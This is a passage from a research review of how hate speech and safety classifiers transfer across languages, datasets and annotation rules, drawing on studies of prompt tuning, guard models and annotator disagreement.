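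Results on XGLM's other tasks were mixed. Prompt tuning raised the average by 2.8 points for recognising names and 1.2 for tagging parts of speech, but by less than 0.1 on PAWS-X, where it did slightly worse in German, French, Japanese and Korean. In tagging, it gained nine points in Greek but lost three each in Arabic and Chinese.

### How far the sentence representations move

To explain their results, Tu and colleagues measured how much each method changes the vector that XLM-R computes for a sentence pair. For 1,000 PAWS-X items in each of seven languages, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

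After training on English paraphrases, the similarity with prompt tuning was 0.58 for English items and 0.59 for Korean items. With full fine-tuning, it was 0.25 for English and 0.15 for Korean. Prompt tuning thus moved the vectors for both languages by about the same amount, while full fine-tuning moved the Korean vectors further than the English ones. This fits the argument that keeping the weights fixed protects what a model knows about text missing from the training set. But even a soft prompt moves the vectors a long way, and after training on inference data the similarity was only 0.31 to 0.36.

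The vectors of English items and their Korean translations also stayed closer together after prompt tuning, with a similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.75 after full fine-tuning. But unrelated English and Korean items had a similarity of 0.89 after prompt tuning and 0.14 after full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning leaves nearly all the vectors pointing the same way, which partly explains the high similarity between translations.

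For a classifier, it matters more whether one boundary separates the labels in every language. Tu and colleagues plotted the vectors for English, German, Japanese and Chinese in two dimensions and drew a boundary for each language. The boundaries nearly coincided after prompt tuning and differed widely after full fine-tuning. Two-dimensional plots distort distances, so they give only a rough picture of how closely the boundaries match.

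### What happens with 80 examples?

These soft prompts were trained on far more data than a small forum has; the English training set for XNLI alone has about 393,000 sentence pairs. Both teams also put vectors at every layer. In *Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2024) put them only at the input and kept the model frozen. They report that training so few parameters can improve transfer to linguistically distant languages, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on vectors at every layer.

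For small training sets, the closest evidence comes from product reviews. In *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer of Prompt-based Tuning with a Unified Multilingual Prompt*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained XLM-R base to predict star ratings from one to five on English Amazon reviews, then tested it on German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese reviews. One of their baselines used a soft prompt, but they trained all the model's weights along with it, so it is a related method rather than prompt tuning.

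With 80 reviews, 16 per star rating, the soft prompt averaged 35.2% accuracy over the five languages, where guessing gives 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 37.9%, and a written English prompt 37.3%. Scores varied by several points between samples, so these differences may be chance. The soft prompt beat ordinary fine-tuning with 20 reviews (29.7% to 26.8%) but trailed it with 1,280 (46.5% to 49.6%). Huang and colleagues' own method, which passes a written English prompt through a copy of the model's lower layers, reached 41.0% with 80 reviews.

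These results give no reason to expect that a soft prompt trained on 80 examples transfers especially well, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because XLM-R base is a small model and its weights weren't frozen. Star ratings are also simpler than safety labels in one respect, since customers in every country used the same five-star scale.

### Hate speech classifiers in a new language

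*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, by Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), covers sixteen hate speech datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. The researchers fully fine-tuned BERT on one language's datasets and tested it on all sixteen. The next table gives macro-F1, in percent, on the nine non-English datasets.

The "flag nothing" column gives the macro-F1 of a classifier that labels every text harmless. If π is the share of hateful texts, this classifier's F1 is 0 on the hateful class and 2(1 − π)/(2 − π) on the harmless class, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is (1 − π)/(2 − π).

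| Test set | Language | Hateful | Flag nothing | BERT trained on English | BERT trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018 | German | 34% | 39.8 | 42.0 | 76.4 |
| GermEval 2019 | German | 34% | 39.8 | 41.7 | 74.8 |
| GermEval 2021 | German | 37% | 38.7 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| HASOC | German | 25% | 42.9 | 47.2 | 73.5 |
| GAHD | German | 43% | 36.3 | 39.2 | 71.0 |
| HaterNet | Spanish | 25% | 42.9 | 43.0 | 67.3 |
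| HatEval | Spanish | 43% | 36.3 | 36.2 | 75.9 |
| Chileno | Spanish | 6% | 48.5 | 48.5 | 55.4 |
| ViHSD | Vietnamese | 18% | 45.1 | 45.2 | – |

The English-trained classifier seems to have flagged almost nothing in Spanish or Vietnamese and very little in German. Mozes and colleagues expected this kind of failure from a model pretrained on one language. This model may have been, but Dang and colleagues don't say whether they used an English-only or a multilingual version of BERT. A lower threshold might also have recovered some of the loss.

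A larger model did much better. Dang and colleagues used LoRA to tune Qwen2.5-14B, a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters, on seven non-Spanish datasets. Its macro-F1 on the pooled Spanish test sets rose from 43.7 to 61.3 after tuning. On HaterNet the tuned model scored 67.3, the same as BERT trained on Spanish. It scored 11 points below the Spanish-trained BERT on each of the other two sets, and its 44.1 on Chileno was lower than a classifier would score by flagging nothing. Dang and colleagues set the threshold at the mean predicted probability of hate, which probably flags too many posts in a dataset where only 6% are hateful.

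### How many examples in the new language?

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly a classifier improves as it is trained on more labelled posts in the target language. They fully fine-tuned XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on tweets, on random samples of 10 to 2,000 tweets, drawing ten samples of each size. In some runs they first trained the model on 20,000 English texts that annotators wrote to be hard for hate speech classifiers. The table gives macro-F1 on held-out tweets from the target dataset.

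| Language | 20, no English | 200, no English | 2,000, no English | 20, English first | 200, English first | 2,000, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

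Training on English first helps a lot when there are 20 target-language tweets and hardly at all when there are 2,000, except in Hindi. Most of the gain from target-language data comes from the first 200 tweets. Röttger and colleagues fitted the curve F1 = β₀ + β₁ ln(N), where N is the number of target-language tweets, so each doubling of N adds the same amount to F1, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. For models trained on English first, that amount ranges from 1.1 points (Hindi) to 2.7 points (Arabic).

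They also write that transfer with no target-language examples does worse than naive baselines, but their fit doesn't clearly support this. They read β₀ as the score at N = 0, where log N is undefined, but it is the fitted score at N = 1. For the models trained on English first, β₀ lies between 0.43 and 0.58, which is above the score of a coin flip in every language but Arabic. A classifier that barely beats a coin flip is still of little use, so their advice to label some posts in the target language holds.

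The sample sizes understate how much labelling was needed, as they do for Mozes and colleagues, because Röttger and colleagues used another 500 labelled tweets per language for development (300 in Arabic). They also trained all the model's weights, so a soft prompt may need a different number of examples.

### Is it the language or the labelling rule?

A new language usually comes with a new labelling rule and different targets of abuse. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) collected pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels. One English dataset counts a post telling Mexicans to stay in their own countries as hate, while a German dataset doesn't count a post saying that "we" want no Russians here. Similarly, one dataset labels a vulgar attack on Donald Trump as hate, but another doesn't give that label to a vulgar attack on Angela Merkel. A classifier that applied its English rule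 perfectly to the German items would get them wrong.

The contradictions occur even between datasets in the same language. In the same list, one English dataset labels an insult to white Dutch farmers as hate, while another labels an insult to white women who watch Oprah Winfrey as not hate.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained classifiers on English posts from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and tested them on the German tweets of GermEval 2018. Only one of GermEval's three categories of offensive tweets, abuse of a group, fits the Stormfront definition of hate, so they moved the other two, insults to individuals and profanity, to the harmless class. This cut the share of positive test items from 34% to 22%.

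Their results suggest that the researchers scored multilingual BERT by the old rule, GermEval's broad definition of offence, and the other two classifiers by the narrower definition of hate. Multilingual BERT had the highest macro-F1 of the three, 0.50, and caught 14% of the positive tweets. But its accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if 34% of the test tweets are positive, while the figures for the other two fit 22%. Different definitions would mean the scores aren't comparable.

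Local targets cause a different kind of error. An ensemble of these classifiers, combined by voting, missed a German tweet that denied intersex people were a real sex. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that such abuse is rare on a white supremacist forum. GermEval also contains a tweet that uses "Mohrenkopf", the name of a chocolate-covered sweet, as a slur for Black people. More English training data is unlikely to teach a model this usage, though it may have learned it from German text in pretraining.

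Röttger and colleagues found that a classifier can fail within one language when the targets of hate change. They also tested their models on Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of about 3,000 test cases per language that covers seven target groups. A model trained on English data and then 20 Arabic tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.60 on the Arabic suite. With 2,000 Arabic tweets, its macro-F1 fell to 0.31, close to the 0.23 it would get by flagging nothing, although its score on held-out tweets from the training dataset rose from 0.52 to 0.70. The Hindi score on the suite also fell, from 0.57 to 0.33, while the Spanish score stayed at 0.80 or above. The Arabic dataset came from keyword searches about hostility between Islamic sects, and the Hindi one from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. Training on more of this data made the classifiers worse at recognising hate against other groups.

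HatEval, by contrast, changes the language and keeps nearly everything else the same. Its English and Spanish tweets come from one shared task on hate against immigrants and women, and 43% of the test tweets in each language are hateful. Judging by the scores, neither half was among the seven datasets that Dang and colleagues used to tune Qwen2.5-14B. The tuned model scored 66.9 on the English half and 64.6 on the Spanish half, up from 61.7 and 54.6 before tuning. BERT, trained on the same seven datasets, scored 58.7 in English and 36.9 in Spanish.

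So a large multilingual model may lose only two or three points from a change of language when the annotation rule and the targets stay the same. The evidence comes from one pair of test sets and one model, tuned with LoRA on tens of thousands of examples, but it suggests that much of the loss in other cross-lingual tests comes from differences between the datasets rather than from the language.

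### Guard models and translated test sets

Developers of guard models report small losses between languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for its guard, BabelGuard-7B, across 13 language settings on the benchmark's basic queries, with English at 0.96. The same team built the guard and the benchmark, and trained the guard on data made for that benchmark, so these scores are closer to a test on the source data than a test of transfer.

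Other teams tested guards on languages left out of training. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes guards trained on between 2 and 12 languages and tested on 20. The guards performed comparably on seen and unseen languages as long as the training set had a moderate variety of languages, and the developers settled on nine training languages. *CREST* (2025) reports that its larger model beat the guards it was compared with in French, Italian and Portuguese, none of which were in its training data. Its scores on unseen languages with little available text were also close to those on the training languages.

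*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another multilingual guard, warns that a high F1 in English can hide a sharp drop in other languages. The guard's developers therefore track false alarms and missed harm separately on PolyGuardPrompts, a 2025 test set made by translating English safety data.

Translating an English test set solves part of the problem described above. Each item keeps its English label, so the share of harmful items and the targets of abuse stay the same, and a drop in the score must come from the language or from bad translation. But a translated test can't measure whether a guard detects abuse that nobody would write in English, such as the German slur. The inherited label may also be wrong under local rules. Röttger and colleagues note that the United Arab Emirates doesn't treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic, so a classifier built on a Western definition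 of hate speech may label items differently from annotators there even if it makes no language errors.

HaloGuard's training data, like PolyGuardPrompts, is translated from English. The two draw on different English texts and were translated separately, so this test is stricter than one on held-out items. A good score would still be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles posts that Korean or Turkish speakers wrote for one another.

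*CultureGuard*'s guards did much better than most general-purpose multilingual models on its safety data, but the paper also cautions that a general model may simply use a different definition of "unsafe" from the one in the paper's annotation guidelines.

### Small soft prompts on safety data

We found no study that trains a soft prompt on a small safety dataset in one language and tests it in another. Ghorbanpour and colleagues used soft prompts on English and German hate speech, but they retuned every prompt on the target dataset. The case for expecting good transfer therefore combines evidence from two different settings. Soft prompts trained on large English datasets transfer slightly better than full fine-tuning on general tasks, and a LoRA-tuned Qwen2.5-14B lost little performance between the English and Spanish halves of HatEval.

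HatEval could also be used for the missing test. A researcher could train a soft prompt for a multilingual model on 80 English tweets and score it on the English and Spanish halves of the dataset. Since the definition, the targets and the share of hateful tweets are similar in both, most of the difference in scores would be due to language. A second soft prompt, trained on 80 Spanish tweets, would show how much of the drop on Spanish a forum could recover by labelling its own posts.

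## What happens when annotators draw the line differently?

HatEval changes the language but keeps the labelling rule. If the labelling rule changes instead, some sentences get a different correct label, and a classifier that has learned the old rule perfectly will get all of those sentences wrong.

### How much accuracy can a change of rule cost?

Suppose the source rule and the target rule give different labels to a share d of the items, and a classifier errs on a share e of the same items under the source rule. With only two possible labels, there are four cases:

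| | Classifier matches the source label | Classifier misses the source label |
|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | Right under the target rule | Wrong under the target rule |
| Rules disagree | Wrong under the target rule | Right under the target rule |

In the bottom right cell, the classifier departs from the source label, and the only other label is the one the target rule requires. If a share o of the items falls in that cell, the error under the target rule is

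(d − o) + (e − o) = d + e − 2o

The overlap o is between 0 and the smaller of d and e, so the error under the target rule is between |d − e| and d + e.

With d = 0.15 and e = 0.05, a set of 1,000 posts contains 150 disputed posts and 50 source errors. If all 50 errors fall on disputed posts, the classifier is wrong on 100 posts under the target rule, or 10%. If none do, it is wrong on 200, or 20%. If it errs at the same rate on disputed and undisputed posts, it is wrong on 185, or 18.5%.

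More source data can reduce e, but it contains no information about which posts the target rule treats differently. As e approaches 0, the upper and lower limits both approach d, so the target error approaches 15%. Fitting the source better can even increase the target error. When more than half of the source errors fall on disputed posts, the target error is below d, and removing those errors raises it. In the most favourable case above, it would rise from 10% to 15%. This could easily happen, because people tend to dispute borderline posts, which classifiers also tend to get wrong.

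The limit applies to a classifier with a fixed threshold. If the target rule is stricter, a lower threshold may be enough. For example, a forum that bans hate speech and coarse language is stricter than one that bans only hate speech, and a classifier that gives coarse posts middling scores can serve both with different thresholds. But if each rule flags posts that the other allows, changing the threshold can't make a classifier that follows one rule follow the other, because it would have to rank the posts in a different order.

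### Detailed guidelines and personal opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, which suits research on what different people find hateful. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written rule, which suits a platform that has to enforce a policy. They argue that most dataset creators don't deliberately choose either approach, so the labels mix a rule with personal opinion.

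In one experiment, 60 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Each was randomly assigned to one of three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. It equals (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. The figures for the personal-opinion group imply a P_e of about 0.67, so its 74% agreement was not much better than chance.

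Two annotators in that group disagreed on 26% of the tweets on average, compared with 6% in the group with detailed guidelines. A classifier that perfectly matched one annotator's opinions would therefore disagree with a typical colleague's labels on about a quarter of the tweets. Some of this disagreement probably reflects carelessness rather than belief, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

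The short definition didn't help. A forum with a one- or two-sentence policy therefore leaves most hard cases to its annotators. Detailed guidelines take far more work, and Facebook's ran to 300 pages in the version a whistleblower shared in 2021. The experiment used one set of guidelines and one small sample of tweets, so the size of the benefit could differ elsewhere. High agreement also doesn't prove that the guidelines express what the forum wants.

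*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline led them to a label, and proposes storing the guideline with each item. This would help when a policy changes. For example, a forum that dropped its ban on profanity could find the labels based only on that guideline and correct just those.

### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Without detailed guidelines, labels depend on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless posts in African American English and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how some of these beliefs correlate with ratings of the anti-Black posts.

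| Annotator's beliefs | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a quarter of the variance in offensiveness ratings. Race made less difference. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, while the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Recruiting a racially balanced group of annotators would therefore not be enough to balance their beliefs.

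More conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. If a dataset's annotators become more conservative on average, its labels may become more lenient towards anti-Black posts and harsher towards Black people's ordinary speech. Moving a classifier's threshold can't correct both changes at once.

These correlations don't show how many yes-or-no labels would change, because that depends on where the dataset's creators set the cutoff on the rating scale. A second study was closer to ordinary dataset creation, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. The link between support for unrestricted speech and offensiveness ratings was no longer significant, perhaps because this study shortened each belief scale to a single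 question.

Classifiers can inherit annotators' biases. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of other annotators.

### Disagreement about chatbot safety

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of opinions on whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The replies came from conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something undesirable. For DICES-350, each of 123 raters in the United States judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. For DICES-990, each of 173 raters in the United States and India judged some of the 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

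Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which makes the majority label unstable when opinion is divided. Suppose 40% of potential raters consider a reply unsafe. A random panel of three will have an "unsafe" majority 35% of the time, and two such panels will give the reply different labels 46% of the time. A panel of 104 would have an "unsafe" majority less than 2% of the time. Two datasets with few raters per item can therefore disagree on many borderline items even if their annotators come from the same population. Adding raters removes this disagreement, but not disagreement between populations that hold different views.

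The 104 raters in this example are those left in DICES-350 after Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 for low-quality work. Warning signs included answering suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label, but a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe would also give every conversation the same label. Röttger and colleagues describe the difficulty of telling mistakes from sincere judgments as a general problem with descriptive annotation, which has no correct label to check against.

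Some demographic groups also agreed among themselves more than others did, though the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability of any racial group. White raters were the most likely to choose the most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. There were only 13 multiracial raters, so the results for that group are particularly uncertain.

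### Separating the definition from the data

When a classifier does badly on another dataset, the texts and the labelling rule have usually both changed. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, tried to separate these two effects using weak supervision, which needs no labelled examples. Their method starts with a class name, such as "racist", and adds as many as 100 words with similar embeddings. It groups unlabelled posts by their similarity to these word lists, then trains a BERT classifier on the half it assigns most confidently.

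Jin and colleagues treat a word list as the definition of its class, which let them train on one dataset's posts with definitions derived from another. They used SBIC and the Waseem dataset, a collection of sexist and racist tweets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with macro-F1 in brackets.

| Training posts | Word lists | SBIC to Waseem | Waseem to SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 92.6 (91.6) | 69.8 (58.3) |
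| Source | Target | 93.4 (92.9) | 75.1 (57.8) |
| Target | Target | 96.6 (96.2) | 81.4 (76.6) |

When a classifier trained on Waseem is tested on SBIC, using SBIC's word lists recovers 5.3 of the 11.6 points of lost accuracy. In the other direction, using Waseem's word lists recovers 0.8 of 4.0 points. Jin and colleagues attribute these gains to the definition and the rest of the loss to the data. But the new word lists don't improve macro-F1 at all from Waseem to SBIC, partly because the Waseem training tweets contain the word "Asian" only four times, so the classifier never assigned a post to that class.

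The split might also depend on the order of the changes, because the experiment didn't combine target posts with source word lists. The classifier's task was to name the group that a hateful post attacks, not to decide whether a post is hateful. The study is evidence that both definitions and data matter, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when people disagree about what to ban.

### PersonaHate's results across labelling schemes

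Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, report good results across several labelling schemes. They had eight language models write short monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of different personas, and six automatic judges voted on whether each monologue was hate speech. They then fully fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a 184-million-parameter encoder, on 67,452 of these texts, so the results are evidence about a method related to prompt tuning, not prompt tuning itself. The model's F1 was 71.3% on HateXplain, 78.8% on Davidson, a set of tweets, 70.9% on MHS and 88.9% on HateBenchSet, a set of texts written by language models.

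Zhang and colleagues conclude that their labels align reasonably well with several human annotation standards. However, they removed all items labelled "offensive" from the test sets, which are the items the standards differ on most. This cut the Davidson dataset from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. A forum that bans offensive language and one that bans only hate speech would disagree on the 77% that were removed, so d would be 0.77. The test therefore shows that the classifier does fairly well on clearer cases, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can handle a change in the annotation rule.

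Even with the same judges, requiring a different number of votes changes the labelling rule. Zhang and colleagues tried four vote thresholds on HateXplain, again without the offensive posts.

| Votes needed for "hate" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 67.8 | 95.9 | 79.4 |
| 4 of 6 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 82.1 |
| 5 of 6 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| 6 of 6 | 85.2 | 30.7 | 45.1 |

They chose four votes because that gave the highest F1. This fitted their labelling rule to HateXplain's, so HateXplain is a less independent test than the other three datasets.

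They also asked three people to label 400 of the generated texts, chosen to include both clear and ambiguous cases. The automatic judges' labels matched the human majority on 87% of them. All three people agreed on 281 texts, and the judges matched them on 276 (98%). That leaves about 72 matches among the 119 texts on which people disagreed, or 61%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

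### Small datasets labelled by a few experts

Prompt tuning makes it practical for one or a few people to decide what a classifier learns. The three experts who labelled the 150 answers in Neutral Responses for Mozes and colleagues had an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. This is high agreement for a subjective task, as the kappa for crowdsourced toxicity labels is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The experts agreed more on whether an answer was neutral (0.80) than on whether it was well explained (0.60).

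These kappas and the share of positive labels imply that two experts disagreed about whether an answer was neutral in roughly 10% of cases, and about whether it was well explained in roughly 19%. With three experts, each one differs from the majority vote, on average, half as often as two of them disagree with each other. A classifier that matched the majority vote perfectly would therefore still disagree with a single expert on whether an answer was well explained in about one case in ten.

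Good agreement among three people doesn't show that others would agree with them. The three may share a background or an employer, and one of them had written all the answers. Mozes and colleagues warn that datasets written by one person may introduce more unintended biases because fewer people review the policy, but they add that small datasets may also be easier to review and correct. At a minute per text, someone could check 80 examples in 80 minutes. This would catch slips, but a reviewer who shares the author's assumptions is unlikely to notice a bias that follows from them.

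Labeling mistakes also matter more in a small dataset. One mislabeled example among 80 is 1.25% of the training data and may be the only one of its kind. A larger dataset averages out occasional mistakes and personal quirks, but not a view most of its annotators share.

Mozes and colleagues also suggest that prompt-tuned classifiers match or exceed the quality of human annotation. On the newspaper comments, PaLM with 80 examples scores higher than their human baseline (ROC-AUC 0.62 to 0.76) on all seven labels. But the test measures how well a person or a model predicts the labels of one group of crowdworkers, and PaLM had training examples from which to learn that group's habits. Its higher score shows that it fits their convention well, not that it is better at judging which comments are unhealthy.

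### Wrong labels or a different rule?

The error analysis by He and colleagues complicates their claim that a soft prompt learns its own dataset's definition of toxicity. They attributed ten of T5-base's 20 errors on the election tweets to wrong labels in the dataset.

He and colleagues give the example of a tweet that suggests Donald Trump is guilty of money laundering. The dataset labels it non-toxic, but they see toxicity towards Trump. The annotator may have made a mistake, or the annotators may have regarded accusations of crime as ordinary political criticism. In the second case, the label is correct under their rule and the soft prompt failed to learn that rule. To find out, someone could ask the original annotators to label the tweet again, or check how they labelled similar accusations against other politicians.

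If all ten labels are wrong, correcting them would raise accuracy on the 118 test tweets from about 83% to 92%. The higher figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues looked for wrong labels only among the classifier's errors. Some of the other 98 tweets may also be mislabeled, and correcting those labels would lower accuracy, since the classifier agreed with them.

A similar problem appeared in the task of marking the toxic words in a post. Three annotators reviewed 100 posts with incorrect predictions and attributed 47 of the errors to problems with the original labels. For example, some original annotators had marked harmless words along with the toxic ones, and others had missed a toxic word. These problems look more like inconsistent labelling than a different idea of toxicity, so a written rule about how much text to mark might have prevented many of them.

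### Whose convention should a classifier learn?

When a group has the authority to set the rule, a classifier should fit that group's convention. If a forum for cancer patients bans medical advice, its classifier should flag posts that give it, even those most people would consider helpful. Outsiders' disagreement with those decisions is not evidence that the classifier is at fault.

Learning the annotators' convention is a fault when their labels depart from the rule the classifier is supposed to enforce. Suppose a forum bans insults, and its moderators also tend to flag harmless posts in African American English. A classifier trained on their decisions would score well on held-out decisions by the same moderators while treating some members unfairly. Only a comparison with the written policy, or with labels from other people, would reveal the problem. Presenting one group's convention as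 a general measure of toxicity is also a fault, especially when the audience is researchers who use the scores to compare communities.

Röttger and colleagues note that written guidelines let people see and challenge the belief that a dataset encodes. They also warn that guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people don't help write them. People can't read a soft prompt as they can written guidelines, so a forum that uses one should keep its guidelines and labelled examples where moderators can inspect them.

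An alternative is to predict the views of several groups instead of merging them into one label. Röttger and colleagues describe a 2022 method called jury learning, which predicts how annotators with chosen demographic characteristics would judge a post. They also cite work in which modelling annotators separately improved even the predictions of the combined label. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, included the DICES-990 dataset, with raters grouped by country, age, gender and education.

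Prompt tuning would suit this approach, since a forum could store a separate soft prompt for each group in little space and send moderators the posts on which the predictions differ. None of these studies tests this. Classifiers for groups defined only by demographics could also miss much of the disagreement, because in the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' beliefs about racism and hate speech predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts better than their race did.

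## Are classifiers trained on large datasets less brittle?

Fully fine-tuned hate speech classifiers, which usually train on thousands of examples or more, also lose a lot of accuracy when the dataset changes. This happens even though a training set of 50,000 texts might be expected to depend less on one place and a few annotators than a set of 80.

### Fully fine-tuned hate speech classifiers

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) collects tests of classifiers trained on one dataset and scored on another. In one, Swamy and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT separately on each of four Twitter datasets and tested each classifier on the other three. Macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. In an earlier test by Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), two older kinds of neural network both lost more than 30 points when moved between Twitter hate speech datasets.

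Arango and colleagues (2020) tested two classifiers that were considered state of the art on the Waseem tweets. Each lost about 30 points on HatEval. The researchers also found mistakes in how each classifier's developers had measured its original score. One team had extracted features from the training and test data together, and the other had duplicated examples before splitting the data for cross-validation, which inflates F1. Part of the 30-point drop therefore came from inflated original scores.

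The soft prompts in He et al. lost 4 to 54 F1 points, but that study used different datasets and measured F1 differently, so the two ranges don't show which method transfers better.

Similarity between the source and target datasets seems to matter a good deal. In the BERT experiment, the two datasets that transferred best to each other were collected with similar search terms. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on any one of three datasets scored above 70 on the other two, while classifiers trained or tested on anything else scored around 60 or less. It is less clear what makes a dataset a good source in general. Swamy and colleagues attribute better transfer to a large share of abusive posts, but the two best sources in Wiegand and colleagues' tests had the smallest shares. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that the studies don't agree.

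### More data or more variety?

Large training sets often combine several sources, so they differ from small ones in variety as well as size. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, tried to separate these two effects. They gathered 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets, a third of them hateful, and fully fine-tuned four models about the size of BERT. They trained each model separately on the single dataset that gave the best average, a mix of all the datasets cut down to the same size, and all the data.

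The table shows the average macro-F1 over the test sets of 12 of the datasets, and the macro-F1 on 171 new tweets. BERTweet and TimeLMs were pretrained on tweets.

| Model | Size of single set and mix | Single, 12 sets | Mix, 12 sets | All 58,213, 12 sets | Single, new tweets | Mix, new tweets | All 58,213, new tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,290 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
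| TimeLMs | 1,146 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,146 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 2,098 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |

BERTweet gained 10 points when the same number of training tweets came from many datasets instead of one, and only 1.5 more when the training set grew elevenfold. The other three models were trained on smaller mixes and gained more from the full data, between 6.5 and 7 points. Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude that combining datasets makes a classifier more robust even when the training set is no larger.

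One test set accounts for much of that result. It contains tweets about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, and 97% of them are hateful. The classifiers trained on a single dataset scored between 10 and 20 there, and those trained on the mix scored between 49 and 54. A classifier that flagged every tweet would score 49. On average across the other 11 test sets, training on the mix still leads by 7.5 points for BERTweet and by 1.9 for BERT, but trails by 0.3 for TimeLMs and RoBERTa.

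The mix has two other advantages in the comparison. It included tweets from the same sources as the test sets, so its 12-set average doesn't test transfer. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also balanced hateful and harmless tweets in the mix but not in the single datasets, so the mix differs from them in both variety and class balance.

Every model did better on the new tweets when trained on the small mix than on all the data, probably because of class balance. An expert labelled these tweets, which came from two days of online campaigning in 2022, and only 20 of the 171 are hateful. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 46.9, not far below the 50.7 of BERT trained on everything. Less than 30% of the full training data is hateful, so the models trained on it probably flagged too few tweets. Each hateful tweet changes recall by five points, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

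A large dataset can also have very few examples of a particular kind of harm. HateXplain contributed 8,240 tweets, but only about 20 of the training examples were about disability. When Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained models on HateXplain alone to identify the group under attack, no model classified any of the tweets about disability correctly. Models trained on all the datasets had F1 scores between 71 and 76 on that class.

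*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that varied training data helps, though on a different task, detecting attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Removing sources with restrictive licences from the training data lowered F1 by about 0.16, and longer training on the rest recovered only 0.02. The removal also made the dataset smaller, so the drop could come from less variety, less data or both. More variety may not always help. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025), a review of 140 publications, cites earlier findings that extra datasets help when their content and definitions of toxicity are similar to those of the original data.

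### Leaving out one dataset of 18

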